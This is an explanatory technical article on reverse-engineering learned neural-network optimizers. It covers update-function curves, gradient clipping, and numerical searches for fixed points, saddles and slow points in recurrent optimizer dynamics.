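# Reverse-engineering learned optimizers with fixed points, linearisation and zero-gradient tests

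## Learned optimizers and their internal state

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. A loss function measures how badly the model performs with its current parameters, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters, often many thousands of times, as the loss falls. Commonly used optimizers such as momentum, RMSProp and Adam can each be written in a few lines of algebra, and their designers gave reasons for them that others can check.

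A learned optimizer updates parameters using a rule learned through training. It is usually a small neural network that takes gradients as input and outputs parameter changes. Researchers set its weights by meta-training, in which they run the optimizer on many target problems (the loss functions or models it is meant to train), score the results, and adjust the weights to improve the score. On problems like those it was trained on, it can beat hand-designed optimizers. But nobody chose its rule, and inspecting the weights does not reveal what the rule is.

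In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2021) tried to recover the rule a learned optimizer follows, to see whether it combines textbook techniques or does something new. They treated the optimizer as a dynamical system, one whose state changes from one step to the next by a fixed law. They looked for fixed points, the states where the system comes to rest, and replaced the law near them with a linear approximation that can be analysed with ordinary algebra.

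### One form for many update rules

Most optimizers need some memory of earlier gradients. Maheswaranathan and colleagues write any such optimizer as two equations:

h(k+1) = F(h(k), g(k))

x(k+1) = x(k) + w·h(k+1)

Here k counts the steps, x is one parameter of the target problem and g is the gradient for that parameter. The optimizer state h is the list of numbers that the optimizer carries from step to step. The transition map F computes the next state from the current state and gradient. The readout w is a list of weights, one for each number in the state, and the change in the parameter is the weighted sum of those numbers. A person specifies F, w and the starting state in a hand-designed optimizer, while meta-training sets them in a learned one.

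The equations apply to each parameter of the target problem separately, with the same F and w but a different h for each. This rules out methods such as L-BFGS, which use relations between parameters to estimate the curvature of the loss. It also makes the optimizer much easier to analyse, because it has one input number, one output number and one state vector per parameter, however large the target model is.

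The standard optimizers fit the pattern as follows. The formulas come from *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and leave out Adam's correction for early steps. The learning rate α scales the update, the β's set how slowly old gradients fade, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

| Optimizer | State h | How the state changes | Change of the parameter |
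|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | the latest gradient | h becomes g | −αh |
| Momentum | a running sum m | m becomes βm + g | −αm |
| RMSProp | the latest gradient and a running average v of squared gradients | v becomes β₂v + (1−β₂)g² | −αg / √(v + ε) |
| Adam | running averages m and v | m becomes β₁m + (1−β₁)g; v becomes β₂v + (1−β₂)g² | −αm / (√v + ε) |

Gradient descent and momentum have a linear readout with the single weight w = −α. With the states in the table, RMSProp and Adam need a nonlinear readout, because they divide one stored number by the square root of another and no fixed set of weights can do a division. But if the transition map F computes the ratio and stores it as an extra number in the state, a linear readout can pick that number out. So a learned optimizer with a linear readout can still behave like Adam, provided that F is flexible enough.

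Adam in its usual form also divides m and v by 1 − β₁ᵏ and 1 − β₂ᵏ, because both averages start at zero and are too small at first. The rule then depends on the step number as well as the state. In *Local Convergence of Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimizers*, Bock and Weiß (2021) split Adam into a time-independent part and a disturbance that decays exponentially. Bai and colleagues drop the correction, since both divisors approach 1 during training. A learned optimizer of the form above receives no step number, so any time dependence must come from changes in its state.

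### States at rest and the dynamics around them

Momentum with β = 0.9 is simple enough to work through by hand. At each step, its state h becomes 0.9h + g, where g is the gradient. The state space is the set of all values the state can take. Here h is a single number, so the state space is a line; for a state of 256 numbers, it has 256 dimensions. A run of the optimizer traces a path through this space.

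Suppose the gradient g drops to zero when the state h is 1. The state then goes to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, halving about every seven steps. A state of exactly 0 would not change, because 0.9 × 0 + 0 = 0. So 0 is a fixed point, which is a state that the transition map leaves unchanged for a given gradient. The definition has to include the gradient because the fixed point depends on it. With g held at 1, the state would settle at 10, since 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10.

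Whether a fixed point matters in practice depends on how paths that start near it behave. Bock and Weiß give the standard definitions: a fixed point is stable if every path that starts close enough to it stays close, and attractive if every path that starts close enough converges to it. A fixed point with both properties is asymptotically stable. Momentum's fixed point at 0 is asymptotically stable for any β between 0 and 1.

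The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state, is the tool for checking this in many dimensions. Each entry gives the effect of a small change in one number of the current state on one number of the next. For momentum, the matrix has a single entry, 0.9. If the state differs from a fixed point h* by a small displacement d, the displacement after one step is approximately the Jacobian at h* times d. At a state that is not a fixed point, the approximation has an extra term for the state's own drift, which is one reason to start from the fixed points.

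A large Jacobian is easier to interpret through its eigenvalues than by reading its entries. Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, multiplying by the Jacobian only stretches or shrinks a displacement, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Each such direction is one mode of the linearised dynamics. After n steps, a displacement along a mode has been multiplied by the eigenvalue to the power n, so it fades if the eigenvalue's magnitude is less than 1, grows if it is greater than 1, and persists if it is exactly 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and produce rotation, so the state spirals in or out.

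Adam's two running averages, m and v, are a convenient example of a system with two modes. At the default settings in renn, the code library behind the 2021 study, β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.999. With the gradient held fixed, the Jacobian of (m, v) has these two numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so they are its eigenvalues. A disturbance to m halves in about 7 steps, and a disturbance to v halves in about 700. Someone who did not know Adam's formula could tell from the eigenvalues alone that it keeps one short memory and one long one, but would need the readout to find out what each is for.

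Bock and Weiß quote a theorem that gives conditions under which a linear approximation correctly predicts convergence near a fixed point of a nonlinear map. If the map is continuously differentiable around the fixed point and its Jacobian there shrinks all displacements, then paths of the full nonlinear system that start close enough to the fixed point converge to it exponentially. The theorem does not guarantee that this neighbourhood is large. The smoothness condition also excludes the more common form of Adam's denominator, √v + ε, which has no derivative at v = 0, where the fixed point lies. Bock and Weiß therefore use √(v + ε²) instead.

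Control theorists had described hand-designed optimizers in these terms well before anyone applied them to learned ones. Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, wrote gradient descent, heavy-ball momentum and Nesterov's method as linear systems that receive the gradient as feedback, and *A Passivity-Based Analysis of First-Order Momentum-Based Methods* (2026) starts from the same representation. Lessard and colleagues included the parameter x in the state, so a fixed point is a solution of the optimization problem. But the equations for h above leave the parameter out of the state and treat the gradient as an external input. A fixed point of h at zero gradient is therefore a property of the optimizer alone, and does not determine whether the optimizer will converge on a particular loss function.

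The last tool is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the recorded states vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most of what remains, and so on. Plotting the states on two of these components shows their path in two dimensions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used such plots throughout, and the components that displayed a given mechanism differed from task to task. They were the second and fourth for linear regression, and the first and second for the Rosenbrock function. The method ranks components by how much the states vary along them, without accounting for the readout, so a low-ranked component with a large readout weight can move the parameter more than a high-ranked one with almost no weight.

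### Two lines of research meet

These learned optimizers go back to *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016). Attempts to learn update rules are older, and the paper traces them to around 1990. Andrychowicz and colleagues added a design that could handle tens of thousands of parameters. They used a small recurrent neural network, which feeds its own state back in at the next step, and applied a copy of it to each parameter. The copies shared their weights and kept separate states. Each was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, and had two layers of 20 units.

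Andrychowicz and colleagues cared in principle about the loss at the end of a run, but they scored the optimizer on the sum of the losses at every step. If only the final loss counts, only the final step provides information for training the optimizer, which makes training inefficient. The resulting optimizers beat tuned versions of gradient descent, RMSProp, Adam and Nesterov's method on random ten-dimensional quadratic functions and on a small digit classifier. An optimizer trained on a classifier with 20 hidden units also worked on one with 40 units, and on one with two hidden layers, but it failed when the classifier used ReLU instead of sigmoid activations. A user could not have foreseen this failure from the weights, and Andrychowicz and colleagues remarked that optimizers are inherently hard to visualise because each update depends on the whole run up to that point.

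Separately, researchers, many of them interested in neuroscience, had been developing ways to understand trained recurrent networks. Sussillo and Barak showed in 2013 that an analyst can search numerically for such a network's fixed points and explain its computation with linear approximations around them. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and others applied this method to networks that classify the sentiment of a text. A recurrent optimizer is a recurrent network whose input is a gradient, so in principle the same analysis applies to it unchanged. Sussillo co-authored both the 2013 paper and the 2021 study.

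### The optimizers in the 2021 study

Maheswaranathan and colleagues kept their optimizers simple enough to analyse. Each was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a close relative of the LSTM in which every new state is a mixture of the old state and a new candidate. The gradient was its only input, its readout was linear, and meta-training also set its starting state. The study's 2020 workshop version gives the size as 256 units and reports similar mechanisms with 64 and 128. A GRU with 256 units and one input has about 200,000 weights and stores 256 numbers for each parameter it updates, compared with two for Adam.

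Most later designs do not give each parameter its own learned recurrent memory. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) used one LSTM for each block of parameters and only a feed-forward network for each parameter. The per-parameter network in *Celo2* (2026) has just 197 weights.

The researchers trained separate optimizers for four tasks, where a task is a distribution of related problems:

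- **Random linear regression.** The loss is ½‖Ax − b‖², with A and b drawn at random. It is convex and its curvature is the same everywhere, though it can be much steeper in some directions than in others.
- **The Rosenbrock function**, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)². This is a standard test function of two parameters with a curved, narrow valley that leads to a single minimum. Only the starting point varies from problem to problem.
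- **Two moons.** A network with three hidden layers of 64 units, 8,577 parameters in all, learns to separate two classes of points that form interlocking crescents. Only the initial weights vary.
- **MNIST.** A network with 82,250 parameters learns to classify images of handwritten digits.

To meta-train each optimizer, the researchers unrolled it for 200 steps on a problem, averaged the loss over those steps, and backpropagated through the entire run to compute how each of the optimizer's weights affected that average. They did this for 32 problems at a time, adjusted the weights with Adam, and repeated the cycle 5,000 times. These 160,000 optimization runs per learned optimizer took a few hours on a single TPU core because the problems were so small.

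The length of 200 steps was a compromise. Many earlier researchers had cut long runs into short pieces to save computation, but *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can badly bias meta-training. In one experiment, meta-training tuned only Adam's learning rate, starting close to the best value, and using short pieces moved the learning rate away from that value. In long unrolls, the gradient for the optimizer's weights can grow exponentially, because it contains a product with one factor per step and those factors can be larger than 1. Full runs of 200 steps avoid the bias and are still short enough to train on, but the study provides no evidence about optimizers meta-trained on long runs.

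For comparison, the researchers tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam on each task. They drew 2,500 combinations of settings at random from a grid and kept the one with the lowest average loss over the run, the same score used for meta-training. They made sure the best settings did not lie at the edge of the grid. On 64 test problems per task, the learned optimizers had the lowest average score on all four tasks.

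This comparison is fair but narrow. The test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, which for the Rosenbrock function means the same function with a new starting point. The baselines also had to keep one base learning rate for the whole run, whereas a learned optimizer can change its own as its state changes. A baseline with a tuned schedule might have closed some of the gap. These limits hardly matter for reverse engineering, which only needs an optimizer whose behaviour is worth explaining. It does matter that the researchers picked the best-performing optimizer for each task, because their main results describe only those networks.

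On linear regression, the learned optimizer scored better than momentum, although momentum kept reducing the loss late in the run and ended lower. The score is an average over all 200 steps, so the early steps, when the loss is still large, dominate it.

Meta-training on the average loss barely rewards progress late in a run, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the loss starts at 100. One optimizer cuts it by 20% per step until it stalls at 0.001, after about 50 steps. Another cuts it by 10% per step and never stalls. Over 200 steps, the first has an average loss of about 2.5 and the second about 5, so the first scores much better. But at step 200 the second has reached a loss of roughly 0.00000007, more than ten thousand times lower than the first. Even if the first optimizer's loss dropped to zero instead of stalling, its average would improve by only about 0.03%.

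The choice of score thus helps shape the rule that an analyst later finds. Summing the loss over the run is still common, and *L-SR1* (2025) gives it as the usual form. For a fixed number of steps, it ranks optimizers exactly as averaging does. The renn library also offers the final loss, and meta-training on that would probably have favoured an optimizer that continued to use momentum in the last hundred steps.

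## Plotting the update as a function of the gradient

The most direct way to find out what an optimizer does with a gradient is to give it many different gradients and record how far it moves the parameter each time. Memory complicates this, because the same gradient can produce different updates depending on the optimizer's state. The analyst therefore freezes the state at some value h and varies only the gradient g. The resulting curve is the update function at h:

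Δx(g) = w·F(h, g)

The analyst first runs the optimizer on ordinary test problems and records the gradients it receives and some of its states. The analyst then picks one recorded state h and applies the transition map F to it with each of, say, 200 gradients g spread over the range of the recorded gradients. Each application gives a new state F(h, g), which the analyst uses to compute the update w·F(h, g) and then discards, so that the next application starts from the same h.

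The curve usually falls from left to right, since a positive gradient means that lowering the parameter reduces the loss. Maheswaranathan and colleagues summarise the curve by the size of its slope at g = 0, which they call the effective learning rate. For gradient descent, this equals the learning rate. They found that the curves of their learned optimizers were straight in the middle and flattened at the ends, so the slope at zero describes their response to all but large gradients.

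### Curves of familiar optimizers

The table below gives the update function of four known methods, all with a learning rate α of 0.1 and a negligible ε. Clipping here means limiting the gradient to between −2 and 2 before gradient descent uses it.

| Method | Frozen state | Δx at g = −10 | at g = 0 | at g = 1 | at g = 10 | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | any | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.1 |
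| Gradient descent with clipping | any | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Momentum, β = 0.9 | m = 5 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −0.55 | −1.45 | 0.1 |
| RMSProp, β₂ = 0.99 | v = 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.71 | 0.10 |
| RMSProp, β₂ = 0.99 | v = 100 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.01 |

Gradient descent gives a straight line through the origin, and clipping makes that line flat beyond ±2. With momentum, the line keeps its slope but moves up or down with the stored sum m. At m = 5 it crosses zero at g = −4.5, so the parameter would stop only if the gradient reversed to that value. Learned optimizers show a similar vertical shift, which an analyst can trace to particular modes of the linearised dynamics.

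RMSProp changes the slope instead. Raising v from 1 to 100 cuts the effective learning rate by a factor of ten. The curve is also not quite straight, because the new squared gradient enters the running average before the division, as PyTorch's *RMSprop* documentation shows. At v = 1, a straight line would give an update of −1.0 at g = 10, but RMSProp gives −0.71. Very large gradients give updates close to α/√(1−β₂) in magnitude, which is 1 here for any v.

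A curve that flattens at the ends could therefore come from either clipping or RMSProp. An analyst can tell which by comparing curves from several states. The slope at zero stays the same under clipping but changes under RMSProp, even though RMSProp's ceiling does not.

When v is close to zero, RMSProp's curve is nearly a step from +1 to −1. The lecture slides for the University of Toronto's *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* describe RMSProp as a mini-batch version of using only the gradient's sign.

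*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) used a computer search over short programs to find Lion, an optimizer whose curve is always a step. Apart from weight decay, Lion moves each parameter up or down by a fixed amount η. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, gives the direction as the sign of β₁m + (1−β₁)g, where m is a running average of gradients. With the default β₁ of 0.9 and an m of 0.2, the step is at g = −1.8. Momentum therefore shifts Lion's curve sideways, whereas it shifts a straight line vertically.

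### Clipping in the learned optimizers

Most training code that clips gradients does so by length, shrinking every component by the same factor when the whole gradient vector is too long. Jakovetić, Bajović and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear gradient mappings and stochastic optimization*, distinguish this from clipping each component separately. With a limit of 1, clipping the gradient (10, 1) by length gives about (0.995, 0.0995) and preserves its direction, while clipping it by component gives (1, 1), so the direction changes. The optimizers in the 2021 study can only clip by component because they process one parameter at a time and so have no access to the length. Andrychowicz and colleagues had earlier proposed a variant in which some cells average their outputs across all parameters, partly to make clipping by length possible.

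Some flattening follows from the architecture alone. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GRU, which uses a tanh function to keep the candidate state between −1 and 1. The new state is a mixture of the old state and this candidate, so it stays within fixed limits however large the gradient is, and so does any weighted sum of its 256 numbers. The update from any GRU with a linear readout must therefore stop growing in proportion to the gradient at some point. Meta-training can only influence where that happens, so the question is whether the curve flattens within the range of gradients the optimizer receives.

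The *Appendix for Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* plots the update curves for all four tasks at the initial state, with histograms of the gradients the optimizer encountered. For linear regression, plotted for gradients from −5 to 5, the curve is nearly straight over the range where most gradients fall. For the Rosenbrock function, plotted from −1,000 to 1,000, many more of the gradients fall where the curve flattens.

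The researchers suggest that clipping lets the Rosenbrock optimizer take large steps along the valley without diverging when it strays up the sides, where the loss is far steeper. The Rosenbrock formula makes this plausible. On the valley floor at (−1, 1) the gradient is (−4, 0), but at (−1, 2) it is (396, 200). Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002 would jump from there to about (−1.79, 1.6), beyond the other side of the valley, where the x-component of the gradient is about −1,160 and the next jump is larger. If no coordinate could move by more than 0.1, the point would go to (−1.1, 1.9), which is closer to the floor. The researchers did not remove the clipping from the trained optimizer to test this idea.

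Clipping can also help when gradients are noisy. Jakovetić and colleagues studied heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. They proved that gradient descent with a bounded update function converges on strongly convex losses even if the noise has infinite variance, as long as the noise is symmetric and the step sizes shrink suitably. Without the bound, the parameter estimates have infinite variance. However, the bound discards useful information along with the noise and slows convergence when noise is low. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves a convergence rate for Lion under heavy-tailed noise.

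MNIST is the only one of the four tasks whose gradients are computed from random batches of data, so noise cannot explain the Rosenbrock curve. But a different learned optimizer did reduce extreme noise on MNIST. In *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023) trained an LSTM optimizer on small digit classifiers and measured how far gradients and updates from single batches deviated from those for the full dataset. The deviations were clearly less heavy-tailed in the updates than in the gradients. If the update function had been a straight line with the same slope for every parameter, the tails would have been equally heavy. Overall, though, the optimizer's updates varied more from batch to batch than those of gradient descent, Adam or Lion.

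### The curve that bends back

On MNIST, the update shrinks as the gradient grows past a certain size, instead of levelling off. A sweep from −0.01 to 0.01 is wide enough to show this. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same shape in several optimizers that they trained from different random seeds, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. They could not say what benefit it has, if any.

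A GRU could produce such a curve. Suppose one number in the new state is tanh(g), another is tanh(g/5), and the readout weights are −1 and 0.5. The size of the update rises to about 0.77 near g = 2, where the first number has almost levelled off, and then falls towards 0.5 as the second keeps growing. A GRU's gates also depend on the gradient and could have a similar effect by keeping the old state when the gradient is large.

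Adam's curve can also bend back slightly. With β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and both running averages frozen at 1, the update peaks at 3.29 times the learning rate when g = 111, then declines towards 3.16 times as g increases. The bend requires a non-zero average gradient m. Adam starts with m = 0, so its curve does not bend back at that state, and this effect does not readily explain a curve measured at the learned optimizer's initial state.

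Noise is a more promising explanation for the bend. Statisticians who estimate an average from contaminated data sometimes use functions of this shape, which give a moderate outlier some influence and an extreme one little or none. An unusually large gradient on MNIST may likewise reflect the particular batch more than the loss. If so, an optimizer meta-trained on MNIST with full-dataset gradients should not develop the bend. The convergence proof by Jakovetić and colleagues does not support this explanation, because it assumes that the update function never decreases as the gradient increases.

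### Reading the curve against the gradients

Optimizers with the same curve can behave quite differently, depending on the size of the gradients they receive. If the curve is linear between −1 and 1 and flat outside that range, an optimizer that receives only gradients smaller than 0.1 in magnitude performs plain gradient descent, while one that receives gradients in the hundreds takes steps of a fixed size, with the direction set by the gradient's sign. In the 2021 study, the widths of the MNIST and Rosenbrock sweeps differ by a factor of 100,000. If the researchers had swept the MNIST optimizer from −5 to 5, as they did for regression, the range from −0.01 to 0.01 would have filled 0.2% of the plot's width.

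Rare, large gradients can account for much of an optimizer's movement. If 2% of gradients are 100 times the typical size and the update is proportional to the gradient, that 2% produces about two thirds of the total movement (0.02 × 100 = 2, against 0.98 for the rest). If the curve instead flattens at three times the typical gradient size, their share drops to about 6%. A histogram with an ordinary vertical axis barely shows such a tail, so a logarithmic axis is safer.

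Gradients also tend to shrink as the loss falls. A histogram that pools a whole run mixes early gradients with late ones, which the optimizer receives in a different state. The curve at the initial state strictly applies only to the first step. For later steps, the analyst should pair each curve with gradients recorded near the state at which it was computed.

### Choices and errors

The initial state is a natural one to freeze because every run begins there. It is also useful to freeze states recorded in the middle and at the end of runs, since the slope can change over time even without gradients, and after a series of large gradients. Parameters are usually in different states at the same step, so each has its own curve, and an analyst can plot a random sample of these curves. Averaging the states first is riskier because the optimizer may never visit the average state.

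Newer designs need more care over which inputs are held fixed. *PyLO* (2025), a PyTorch library of learned optimizers, lists inputs that include the gradient, running averages of it with three decay rates, and a clipped copy. For each trial gradient, the analyst has to recompute the clipped copy and update the running averages from the same stored values, because varying the raw gradient alone would test combinations of inputs that cannot occur.

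The slope at zero is a poor summary when the curve is not straight there. PyTorch's RMSProp starts with v = 0 and adds an ε of 10⁻⁸ to the square root. With α = 0.1, its effective learning rate at the first step is ten million, although no gradient can move the parameter by more than 1. For Lion, the slope can be too small instead. With m = 0.2, the curve is flat at g = 0, so the effective learning rate is zero, but Lion still moves the parameter by its largest possible step.

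In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues plotted update functions for an LSTM optimizer that changes an image's pixels to give it the style of another image. They followed single colour values over 32 steps and often found step-like curves, as with Adam. The way they preprocessed the gradient may partly explain this shape. The optimizer received the gradient's sign and the logarithm of its size, but for gradients smaller than about 0.000045 it instead received the gradient multiplied by about 22,000. A slope at zero would therefore have described only that tiny range. A useful check is to fit a straight line over the middle 90% of recorded gradients. If its slope differs much from the slope at zero, the analyst should report the whole curve.

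At some steps, the LSTM's curve ran the opposite way to Adam's, so that a larger gradient raised the parameter more. The optimizer may still have been descending the loss, because a gradient can also affect later updates through the optimizer's state. For example, an optimizer that stores each gradient and applies it one step late has a flat update function and an effective learning rate of zero, but it still performs gradient descent.

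Momentum and gradient descent have the same curve when m = 0, for any β. If the gradient then stays at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, gradient descent moves the parameter by 0.1 at every step. Momentum with β = 0.9 moves it by 0.1 at the first step, 0.19 at the second and nearly 1 by the fortieth. With β = 0.99, the steps would approach 10. The difference comes entirely from how the state changes between steps, which the sweep leaves out.

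## Finding fixed points and slow points

To study how one state leads to the next, the analyst first needs the optimizer's fixed points. For momentum, the analyst can find them by solving 0.9h + g = h. For a GRU with 256 units, the same condition gives 256 nonlinear equations in 256 unknowns. No general formula solves them, so the analyst has to search numerically.

Holding the gradient at some value g* and applying the transition map F until the state stops changing finds attractors, the fixed points that draw in nearby states. It misses saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. Suppose a saddle has one eigenvalue of 1.1 and all the others are below 1 in magnitude. In the linear approximation, a state that starts a millionth of a unit away along the repelling direction is a whole unit away after 145 steps. Running the system backwards turns repellers into attractors,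 but it also misses saddles, because they still repel along some directions. The transition map may also have no inverse, in which case the system can't be run backwards.

### Turning the search into a minimisation

In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) studied networks whose state x changes continuously in time according to dx/dt = F(x). F(x) is the velocity of the state, so it is zero at a fixed point. They searched for states that minimise q(x) = ½|F(x)|², where the bars denote the length of a vector. This is the kinetic energy of an object of unit mass moving with velocity F(x).

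A learned optimizer moves in steps, and its F gives the next state instead of a velocity. The difference between the next state and the current one therefore takes the place of the velocity:

q(h) = ½|F(h, g*) − h|²

Maheswaranathan and colleagues minimised this function for their learned optimizers. It is never negative, and it is zero only at fixed points. For momentum with β = 0.9 and g* = 1, it is ½(1 − 0.1h)², which is zero at h = 10.

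In continuous time, a fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a negative real part, while in discrete time every eigenvalue must have a magnitude below 1. Simulating a continuous system in small time steps Δt turns an eigenvalue μ into 1 + μΔt. An eigenvalue of 0 in Sussillo and Barak's paper therefore corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1 for an optimizer, and both describe a direction in which displacements persist.

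Minimising q finds saddles because q depends only on how fast the state moves, not on its direction. If J is the Jacobian at a fixed point and I is the identity matrix, a state at a small displacement d from that point moves by about (J − I)d in one step. Near the fixed point, q is therefore about ½|(J − I)d|², a bowl whose lowest point is the fixed point. An eigenvalue of 1.1 gives the same curvature as one of 0.9, and the bowl is flat in some direction only if J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1.

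Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The system has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at (0, 0), where the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37. Trajectories that approach the saddle turn away and end at one of the attractors. Sussillo and Barak minimised q starting from points on such trajectories, and two of the minimisations ended at the saddle.

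### The procedure

For a learned optimizer, the whole search runs as follows.

1. Run the optimizer on ordinary target problems and record the states it passes through.
2. Draw a random sample of these states as starting points.
3. Choose the gradient g*, usually zero at first, and freeze the optimizer's weights.
4. From each starting point, adjust the state h to make q as small as possible.
5. Keep the end points at which q is below a chosen tolerance.
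6. Merge end points that nearly coincide, keeping the copy with the lowest q.
7. Discard points far outside the region that the starting states occupy.
8. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and count the eigenvalues with a magnitude above 1. A point with none is an attractor, a point with nothing else is a repeller, and the rest are saddles.

The function q usually has many minima, and a single start would find only one of them. Starting from many recorded states can find more, and it favours minima near real trajectories, which are the most likely to affect the optimizer's behaviour. The number of starts varies with the purpose. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) used 10,000 states from networks classifying the sentiment of texts. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*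 (2026) used six for each of two rhythms: the network's average state during the rhythm and five slightly perturbed copies of it. These six starts can show whether there is a fixed point near the average, but they are too close together to show what other fixed points the network has.

Any standard minimiser works for the fourth step. Sussillo and Barak used a second-order method, which accounts for the curvature of q. They approximated that curvature by a product of first derivatives. This approximation improves as the search nears a fixed point. RNNToolkit, a PyTorch library for analysing recurrent networks, uses Adam instead.

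A GRU shows why the seventh step is necessary. Very large state values can make its gates preserve the old state almost unchanged. The minimiser may then move far outside the range from −1 to 1 and reach a tiny q at a state that the optimizer could never visit.

### Tolerances and software

Tolerances for q vary widely. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a study of recurrent networks that classify what a user wants, accepts points with q below 10⁻⁸. The study of rhythms uses 10⁻¹⁰ but defines q without the factor ½. RNNToolkit's default is 10⁻¹², and Sussillo and Barak set their minimiser's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰ for the flip-flop network described below.

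Floating-point precision limits how strict the tolerance can be. RNNToolkit uses single precision by default, where a number near 1 has a rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Errors of that size in all 256 numbers of a GRU's state would give a q of about 5 × 10⁻¹³ even at an exact fixed point. A tolerance much below 10⁻¹² therefore needs double precision.

Even when q is small, a point can also be much farther from the fixed point in some directions than in others. At a q of 10⁻¹², the state moves by 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per step. Along a mode with eigenvalue λ, the distance to the fixed point is this step divided by 1 − λ, which is 0.000014 for an eigenvalue of 0.9 but 0.0014 for an eigenvalue of 0.999. Two minimisations that approach the same fixed point from opposite sides along the slower mode could therefore stop 0.0028 apart. RNNToolkit only merges points that lie within 0.001 of each other,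 so it would count two fixed points. An optimizer with a long memory can thus appear to have a row of fixed points. If tightening the tolerance shrinks the row to a point, the extra fixed points were an artefact.

By default, RNNToolkit starts Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 and stops after 5,000 iterations. Adam typically moves each number by no more than about the learning rate per iteration, so the search can change each number in the state by only about 0.5, a quarter of the range of a GRU unit. The library also uses the tolerance to decide when to stop, but it keeps points that are still above the tolerance when the iterations run out, so the analyst has to filter the results by q.

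The best-known tool for the search is FixedPointFinder, which Golub and Sussillo (2018) released as open-source software. Earlier programs used derivatives worked out by hand for one type of network, so changing the architecture meant deriving them again. FixedPointFinder computes the derivatives automatically and accepts any differentiable function that takes an input and a state and returns the next state. A learned optimizer's transition map has this form. The tool has PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, and it returns the Jacobian with each point. The user can also assign a different constant input to each starting state, which is convenient for studying many gradient values at once. For an LSTM optimizer, the state must include both the hidden state and the cell state.

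### States that are almost at rest

A minimisation can end where q is small but not zero, because it stops wherever the gradient of q, (J − I)ᵀ(F(h, g*) − h), is zero. The gradient is zero at a fixed point, where F(h, g*) = h. It is also zero if the remaining movement F(h, g*) − h is not zero but (J − I)ᵀ maps it to zero, which is possible only if J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. According to Sussillo and Barak, most local minima of q with non-zero values in recurrent networks are of this second kind.

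A slow point is not exactly fixed, but it can still be a good place to linearise. Sussillo and Barak expand the movement around a candidate state into a constant term (the drift at the candidate itself), a linear term and a quadratic term, and require the linear term to be larger than both of the others. Suppose the three terms are 0.0001, 0.1d and 0.5d² in size at a distance d from the candidate. The linear term is then larger than the constant term at distances above 0.001 and larger than the quadratic term at distances below 0.2, so the linear approximation is useful between those distances. At an exact fixed point, the constant term is zero, so there is no lower limit.

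A slow point in this sense need not be a minimum of q. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo kept every state whose drift was much smaller than the linear term. Sussillo and Barak collected slow points by stopping each minimisation as soon as q fell below a cutoff. Otherwise the minimiser would continue towards the lowest point, and the results would not cover the slow region. They used these points to analyse a network that averages its last two inputs and stores them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points.

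Their simplest example of a slow point without a fixed point has two variables and an adjustable constant a:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

At a fixed point, the second equation requires x₂ = x₁, and the first then becomes (x₁ − ½)² = −a. With a = −0.3, there are two solutions, at x₁ ≈ −0.05 and x₁ ≈ 1.05. As a rises to zero, they move together and merge at ½. With a = 0.3, there is no solution, because a square cannot be negative.

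However, q still has a minimum, at x₁ = ½ and x₂ = ½ + a/2. Both velocities there are −a/2, so q is ½(a²/4 + a²/4) = a²/4, or 0.0225 for a = 0.3. The Jacobian has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and its eigenvalues are 0 and −2. (The paper prints the second as −√2, but multiplying the matrix by its eigenvector (1, −1) gives (−2, 2).) A displacement along (1, −1) halves every 0.35 units of time, while along (1, 1) the linear term is zero and only the drift remains. Trajectories from a wide area therefore converge on one narrow channel and move slowly along it, past where the fixed points used to be. Sussillo and Barak call this remnant a ghost.

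Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, define a ghost more strictly, as a local minimum of q where the speed is not zero and which attracts trajectories along every direction except the drift direction. They show that motion along the drift direction approximately follows dκ/dt = r + κ², where κ is the position and r sets the speed at the slowest point. A trajectory takes a time proportional to 1/√r to pass the ghost, so this time becomes very long as r approaches zero.

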